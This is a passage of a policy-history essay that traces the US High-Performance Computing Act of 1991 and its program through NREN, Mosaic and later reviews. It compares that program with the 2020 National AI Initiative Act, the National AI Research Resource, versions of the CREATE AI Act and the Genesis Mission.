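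The scientists planned to combine the model with an atmospheric model. Their software, the Parallel Ocean Program, long outlasted the computer. The National Center for Atmospheric Research later adopted it as the ocean component of its climate model, which researchers around the world have used. One of the disputed Thinking Machines computers therefore produced useful science, although a single success cannot show that it was the best computer for the job.

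Other teams did not use the machines DARPA favored. NSF, with DARPA's support, funded sixteen grand challenge groups. One of them, with members at the University of Minnesota, wanted to simulate turbulence in a cube divided into a billion zones. Silicon Graphics, a workstation company, linked sixteen of its computers, each with twenty processors, to run the simulation. It ran for about a week at a sustained 4.9 billion operations per second, 30 percent of the system's theoretical peak. This was far below record speeds but fast enough for the problem, and the hardware was commercially available.

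### The Internet, NREN and Mosaic

People credit the Act with the network more often than with any other part of the program, but the Act's effect is hardest to find there. DARPA had developed the Internet's basic protocols in the 1970s and early 1980s. NSF had started NSFNET in 1986 to connect its supercomputer centers, and had begun upgrading the network's backbone to 45 million bits per second before Bush signed the Act. HPCC money then helped the backbone keep pace with an Internet that was doubling in size every year.

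By 1995 the Internet included more than 27,000 networks in the United States and 21,000 elsewhere. In their 1995 report, the agencies attributed its recent expansion beyond their own research community to investment by schools, public services, companies and individuals.

A separate 1992 law allowed NSFNET to carry more traffic unrelated to research and education. NSF then arranged for private carriers to take over, and on 30 April 1995 it shut down the NSFNET backbone. Regional networks bought their long-distance service from commercial companies, whose networks connected at a few exchange points. The transfer was broadly consistent with the Act's instruction to use commercial services and encourage private investment, but NSF had been considering such a move before the Act passed.

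Nobody built the gigabit NREN that the Act described. According to GAO's second report on the program (1994), the name by then covered two separate activities. One was upgrading and connecting the agencies' existing networks. The other was gigabit research, which NSF and DARPA carried out mainly on five experimental networks. DARPA also had a sixth network of its own.

The six networks connected only 24 sites. Telephone companies and other firms provided the fiber-optic cable and transmission equipment for free. Most networks ran at 2.4 gigabits per second. The fastest long-distance transfers between individual computers were 0.5 to 0.8 gigabits per second, because the computers' connections were slower than the networks. One network linked supercomputers in California with one at Los Alamos so that they could work on the same problem. Another let doctors experiment with planning radiation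 treatment in three dimensions.

The network that NSF opened for its supercomputer centers in 1995 gave researchers a working service, but it ran at 155 million bits per second, less than a sixth of the speed in the Act. Telephone companies did learn how to run faster networks from the gigabit experiments, but those experiments were already under way in 1990, and the Act only added a deadline.

The case for crediting the program is stronger for Mosaic, the browser that made the World Wide Web easy to use, because program money helped pay for it. Programmers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois wrote Mosaic. The center was one of four that NSF supported, and GAO confirms that all four were in the HPCC budget. In their 1994 list, the agencies described Mosaic as the work of an NSF supercomputer center.

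But the center had opened in the 1980s and would probably have had NSF funding without the Act. The web itself came from CERN, the European physics laboratory. No one had planned for a browser, either. The agencies called Mosaic an "unpredicted" success, and the National Research Council called it "entirely unexpected". By 1995 people were downloading about 100,000 copies a month. The program had paid for computers and for programmers who were free to try something new. This was a real achievement, but it had little to do with the program's targets.

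### The turn to the information superhighway

The program changed direction in 1993, when Gore became Vice President. In February he and President Clinton published a technology strategy that called for the government to support private companies' technology directly. They argued that the country could no longer wait for the benefits of defense and space research to reach industry. The strategy was close to the "industrial policy" that Bush's advisers had tried to avoid.

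The new aim was a "national information infrastructure", or information superhighway, which private companies would build and run. It would connect computers and databases that people could use for schooling, medicine, business and public services. In April 1993, Clinton's science adviser, John Gibbons, told the House science committee that the HPCC program had an "important role" in developing the infrastructure (*Information Infrastructure and HR1757*, 1993).

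The bill in the title of Gibbons's testimony was the *High Performance Computing and High Speed Networking Applications Act of 1993*, from Representative Rick Boucher of Virginia. It would have added a third title to the 1991 Act and authorized $364 million over five years for education, the same for health care, and $310 million to connect schools, libraries and local governments and train their staff. It would also have restored two provisions that Congress had left out in 1991: a formal five-year plan, and a review by FCCSET of the agencies' budget estimates before they went to Congress.

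Telephone companies wanted limits on federal support for networks because they feared the government would subsidize a competitor. Researchers and librarians worried that such limits would cut off their access. Osuna and Weingarten reported that the two sides negotiated new wording for the House bill that June. The House passed the bill in July, but neither it nor a related Senate bill became law.

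The administration expanded the HPCC program without a new law. For fiscal 1994 it added a fifth component, Information Infrastructure Technology and Applications, and a set of "national challenges," such as digital libraries and health care, alongside the grand challenges.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Congress had several reviews of the program to draw on. GAO completed its first audit in May 1993, and the Congressional Budget Office published *Promoting High-Performance Computing and Communications* that June. GAO issued a second report in November 1994, and the National Research Council published its report in February 1995.

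In its second report, GAO praised the research but thought the management was too loose for the program's new purpose. The agencies had not ranked their technical goals. They had no plan for evaluating the program, although OSTP had required evaluation plans for all such programs since October 1992. The coordination office, set up in September 1992, had no authority over the agencies' budgets, and its part-time director also ran the National Library of Medicine.

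The budget figures were unreliable too. NSF included its research on optical computing, for example, while DARPA left its own out. GAO's two reports give different totals for fiscal 1993, $796 million and $750 million. Nearly all of the difference is the National Security Agency's share, which GAO left out of the second total because the agency had not officially joined until 1994.

GAO wanted a technical agenda that gave each priority a target budget and a list of expected results. Gibbons accepted the need for clearer priorities and more consistent budgets but objected to central control. GAO replied that it had not recommended central control.

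The National Research Council, by contrast, doubted that any one person or organization could plan the best program, because major ideas in computing had usually taken 10 to 15 years to reach the market, often in forms that nobody had foreseen. It wanted agencies to keep control of their own money, with a stronger coordination office to help them cooperate. It judged the program "generally successful so far", but acknowledged that this was a qualitative judgment of an effort only three years old. Ivan Sutherland, one of the committee's chairmen, had run DARPA's computing office in the 1960s, so the committee was not a detached judge of federal computing research. Still, Mosaic is good evidence for the committee's point about planning, since no list of expected results would have included it.

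The two bodies also disagreed about hardware. In 1993 GAO had wanted DARPA to buy from more manufacturers. The National Research Council wanted the program to stop both paying companies to develop commercial machines and buying machines to stimulate the industry. It preferred research by universities, alone or with companies. DARPA's decision to shrink its purchasing scheme was closer to the Council's advice than to GAO's.

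Reviewers disagreed about the size of the new information superhighway effort, the program's fifth component. The National Research Council called it the largest component. GAO reported doubts about whether the program had really changed, because the component's projects in areas such as education and health care received little money compared with hardware. Both could be right, since the component also paid for general network and software research, but the agencies' inconsistent categories make this hard to check.

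Both bodies agreed that software lagged behind hardware. The National Research Council also pointed out that the program had grown partly because agencies moved existing projects into it each year. Its budget had risen from $489 million in fiscal 1991 to a request of more than $1.1 billion for 1995, but the council could not separate the new money from the old because each agency counted differently. It warned that nearly all federal computing research carried the HPCC label, so a cut to the program could damage work unrelated to supercomputers.

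GAO and the National Research Council both urged the White House to appoint the outside advisory committee that the 1991 Act required. Officials blamed the delay on concerns about conflicts of interest. The program got a full-time coordinator in March 1995, a month after the Council asked for one, but Clinton did not establish the advisory committee until February 1997, after the deadline for both of the program's targets had passed.

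## How later AI laws and the National AI Research Resource use the model

The High-Performance Computing Act is still law, but its program now has a wider scope and a new name, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program. NITRD's legislative history lists four amending laws between 1998 and 2017. In 1998 Congress shifted the program's focus from the National Research and Education Network (NREN) to the Internet. In 2007 it told agencies to report their spending under shared subject headings, and in 2014 it added plans for cybersecurity research. In 2017 it replaced "high-performance computing" with "networking and information technology" and made the new name official. The coordination office had used that name since 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service.

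Congress last amended the Act in December 2022, and the current text still does not mention artificial intelligence. It keeps the budget crosscut almost unchanged but authorizes no specific sums. It also requires agencies to write strategic plans with schedules and measures of progress, the kind of formal planning that Gore wanted in 1991 but did not get.

By fiscal 2016 the program's budget was about $4.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, roughly nine times the 1991 figure without adjusting for inflation. As in the 1990s, this total includes whatever agencies count as part of the program, so it is little help in judging what coordination added.

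Congress used much the same structure for quantum computing. The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 set up a coordination office in OSTP, an interagency subcommittee and an outside advisory committee. It also provided for up to $1.275 billion over five years, to come out of the agencies' regular appropriations.

### The 1991 and 2020 Acts compared

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization. Its main provisions compare with those of 1991 as follows:

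| Subject | 1991 Act | 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Finds that foreign competitors are challenging the US lead | Has no findings, but aims for continued US leadership |
| Coordination | Director of OSTP | A dedicated office in OSTP and an interagency committee |
| Advisory committee | Assesses progress, balance and US leadership | Also assesses ethical, legal, safety and security issues |
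| Budget reporting | Agencies label their spending and the budget office publishes it | The interagency committee also proposes a coordinated budget |
| Agency duties | Seven agencies, chiefly NSF, NASA and Energy | Chiefly NSF, Energy and NIST |
| Money authorized | $2.9 billion over five years, mostly within existing ceilings | About $6.3 billion over five years, three-quarters of it for NSF |
| Risk | Computer security and privacy | Also a voluntary framework for managing AI risks |

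Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas introduced the 2020 Act as a House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) opened with nine findings, none of which named a foreign rival. They covered researchers' poor access to data and computing, the lack of standards, and the government's weak understanding of how AI might affect ethics, national security and jobs. The final law dropped the findings, and the chapter of the U.S. Code that contains it, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), begins with definitions.

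The director of OSTP co-chairs the coordinating committee, and the other chair rotates each year among the Commerce Department, NSF and the Energy Department, according to the U.S. Code. The committee must propose "an annually coordinated interagency budget" to the budget office, in FindLaw's copy of the text. Gore and Boucher both tried and failed to get FCCSET a comparable role. On paper, this makes the requirement the largest advance on the 1991 act, although in practice the committee can only propose a budget.

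The two laws differ most on risk. In 1991 Congress worried about the security of networks and the privacy of data on them. In 2020 Congress asked the advisory committee whether the program was dealing adequately with "ethical, legal, safety, security, and other appropriate societal issues", in the words of the U.S. Code. Congress also had NIST write the risk framework. Neither provision lets anyone stop a company from building or releasing a system.

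### Borrowing or family resemblance

There is little direct evidence that the drafters of the AI laws copied the 1991 Act. The findings of Johnson's bill do not mention it, and neither do the two 2026 versions of the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) permanent. Both versions amend the 2020 Act instead.

Congress had asked for a task force to plan NAIRR. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) took the resource's governance model from the national facilities for synchrotron, neutron and high-magnetic-field research rather than from the 1991 Act. At those facilities, one agency looks after the core, and other agencies, companies and institutions pay for experimental stations around it.

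The first of two firmer connections is administrative. Agencies report their AI research spending in the NITRD supplement to the President's budget, so a reporting system that dates from the 1991 Act now tracks spending under the 2020 AI law. Eleven departments, plus NSF and NASA, reported such spending in the fiscal 2023 edition.

The second is personal. Johnson cosponsored Boucher's 1993 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, as did Anna Eshoo of California, who later introduced the first CREATE AI Act. Both knew the older program well, which makes borrowing plausible but does not prove it, since Congress had already used the same parts (a White House office, a committee of agencies, outside advisers, a combined budget table) for nanotechnology and quantum research. Calling the 1991 Act the model for the AI laws is an inference from their similarity. It is safer to call it an early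 example of a structure that Congress now habitually uses.

### How NAIRR works

The idea came from universities. In 2020, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who lead Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a "national research cloud" because academic researchers could no longer afford the computing power and data that AI research needed. Congress responded by creating the Task Force. Under the U.S. Code, its twelve members were divided equally among government, universities and private organizations. Li and a vice president of Google Cloud were both members.

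Under the Task Force's plan, researchers would log in to NAIRR through a single portal and apply for time on machines owned by federal laboratories, universities or commercial cloud companies. NAIRR would not own a central supercomputer. NSF would house a management office, which would pay an independent organization to run the portal and handle applications. A steering committee of agencies would set the strategy, and its members would pay for the machines and data. The system would keep open data in one part and legally protected data in another with tighter controls.

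The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources. It proposed a new $750 million round of investment every two years, with each round's equipment lasting six years, so that about a third of the system would always be fairly new. It based these figures on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, adjusted because researchers had requested more computing time than was available. This gave a cost of about $53 million per thousand users.

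The system would at first give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each on a machine with four graphics processors (GPUs), and would later serve 150,000 people. If half as many people got that allowance, the system could also support up to 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

The existing pilot is much smaller. NSF opened it in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. By August 2025, it had connected more than 400 research teams to computers, data and models.

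The part of the older program that NAIRR most resembles is the NSF supercomputer centers. Both respond to academics' complaint that they cannot get access to the computers their work requires, and both ration time by judging proposals. The amended 1991 Act already directs NSF to provide high-end computing "for all science and engineering disciplines", and directs the program as a whole to give researchers sustained access to some of the most advanced systems in the world. Bromley's objection to Gore's bill, that the agencies already had all the authority they needed, applies at least as well to a NAIRR law.

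The comparison with NSFNET is weaker. The portal would join scattered machines into one service, somewhat as NSFNET connected the centers. But NSF built its network when no company sold such a service to universities, and withdrew once companies did. Companies already sell AI computing, but academics can't afford enough of it, so NAIRR would be a subsidy with no obvious date for handing over to the market.

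### The CREATE AI Act

Eshoo's 2023 bill expired when that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025. The new version authorized no specific sum and added a section letting the program accept donations from companies and federal agencies. It kept a steering group of agencies, each of which could contribute resources or money (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

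Two more versions appeared in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act*, introduced in April by Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker, gives NSF one year after enactment to establish NAIRR. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) requires NSF to establish NAIRR only if the agency's director decides that the pilot has succeeded, and it sets no test of success and no deadline. It identifies the pilot by reference to a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

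Both versions allow in-kind contributions and let NSF charge fees, provided that some access stays free. Neither authorizes a specific amount of money. Both put NSF in charge and drop the separate steering group, although the House version directs NSF to coordinate with the AI Initiative's interagency committee. Neither includes a budget crosscut, which would require agencies to identify in their budget requests what they will contribute to NAIRR.

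On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved its version by 29 votes to 0, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) still listed that approval as the latest action. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

NSF has gone ahead without a statute. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked for a "lean and sustainable" operation to succeed the pilot. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). Both universities had a member on the Task Force, and San Diego has hosted a supercomputer center since NSF's first round in the 1980s. A month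 earlier NSF had announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs, to be shared with state governments, companies and philanthropies. The HPCC program also started before its statute, but the President's budget already included a large increase for it.

### The Genesis Mission and the grand challenges

Unlike NAIRR, whose users would choose their own topics, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission revives the grand-challenge method, in which officials choose the problems. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 and gave the department 60 days to list at least twenty scientific and technical challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department was also to build a platform combining its laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models, and to try it on at least one challenge within 270 days.

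The mission resembles the 1991 program and even includes fusion, which was on OSTP's original list. But one department runs the mission, whereas the HPCC program spread its challenges over several agencies. AI, which was removed from the text of the 1991 Act during drafting, is now the main tool. Like the HPCC program, the mission depends on Congress for funds.

### Does the template still fit?

In the early 1990s the government paid for many of the fastest computers in the world. Companies now own most of the machines that train leading AI models, and NAIRR would not change that. At full size, which nobody has funded, NAIRR would supply 140 to 180 million hours a year on four-GPU machines, equivalent to about 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs running continuously. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in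 2026. A million chips would be at least twelve times as many as NAIRR would have at full size, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ.

Supporters answer that universities need enough computing for independent research, which takes less than matching a company. Obernolte told his committee that otherwise "advanced AI research might only be done behind closed doors", as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The Task Force expected NAIRR to support auditing, testing and safety research, and to train students. Much of that work does not require the largest models. The supporters' argument holds for most academic projects, but not for research on how the newest systems behave during training. The Task Force's reference point, GPT-3, was already more than two years old when the Task Force reported.

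A second worry is that the money would flow to the companies whose dominance NAIRR is meant to offset. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, raised this objection in 2021. The Task Force recommended negotiating cloud contracts, building on existing federal arrangements with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But it wanted discounted rates, competitive selection and at least 18 suppliers, including public and university sites. DARPA favored Intel and Thinking Machines, which is a reason to watch how the contracts work in practice. Donations carry a related risk, because a company that donates credits for its own cloud gains users who learn to depend on it, and it can stop donating.

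The template organizes research spending, so it also provides no means of controlling AI. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a wider bill that combines NAIRR with safety provisions for the most advanced models and limits on state AI laws. That may help NAIRR, because the Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing researchers, thinks the NAIRR bill needs to be part of a larger package to pass. But it also ties a measure with no recorded opponents in committee to the far more divisive question of whether federal law should override state AI laws.

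Funding is the hardest problem for NAIRR. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), CRA did not support the bill's reliance on donations or its lack of a budget figure. It warned that if Congress did not provide funds, NSF would have to take them from its other work, and private gifts were unlikely to make up the difference. It questioned whether running such a program without federal support was prudent. The bill's sponsors reply that shared and donated resources let NAIRR succeed "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure".

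The pilot gives the sponsors some support, since it has served hundreds of teams on borrowed and donated machines. But the plan was to serve 150,000 users, and it assumed $375 million a year for resources alone. The House committee could also have set an amount for NAIRR, since on the day it approved NAIRR without one, it authorized $20 million a year for the government's AI standards center, a sum that Obernolte called "insufficient".

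The 1991 Act at least set funding amounts for seven agencies. Under the House text, NAIRR would instead depend on whatever resources NSF and its partners could spare, and on the NSF director's assessment of the pilot. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF's leadership was in doubt.
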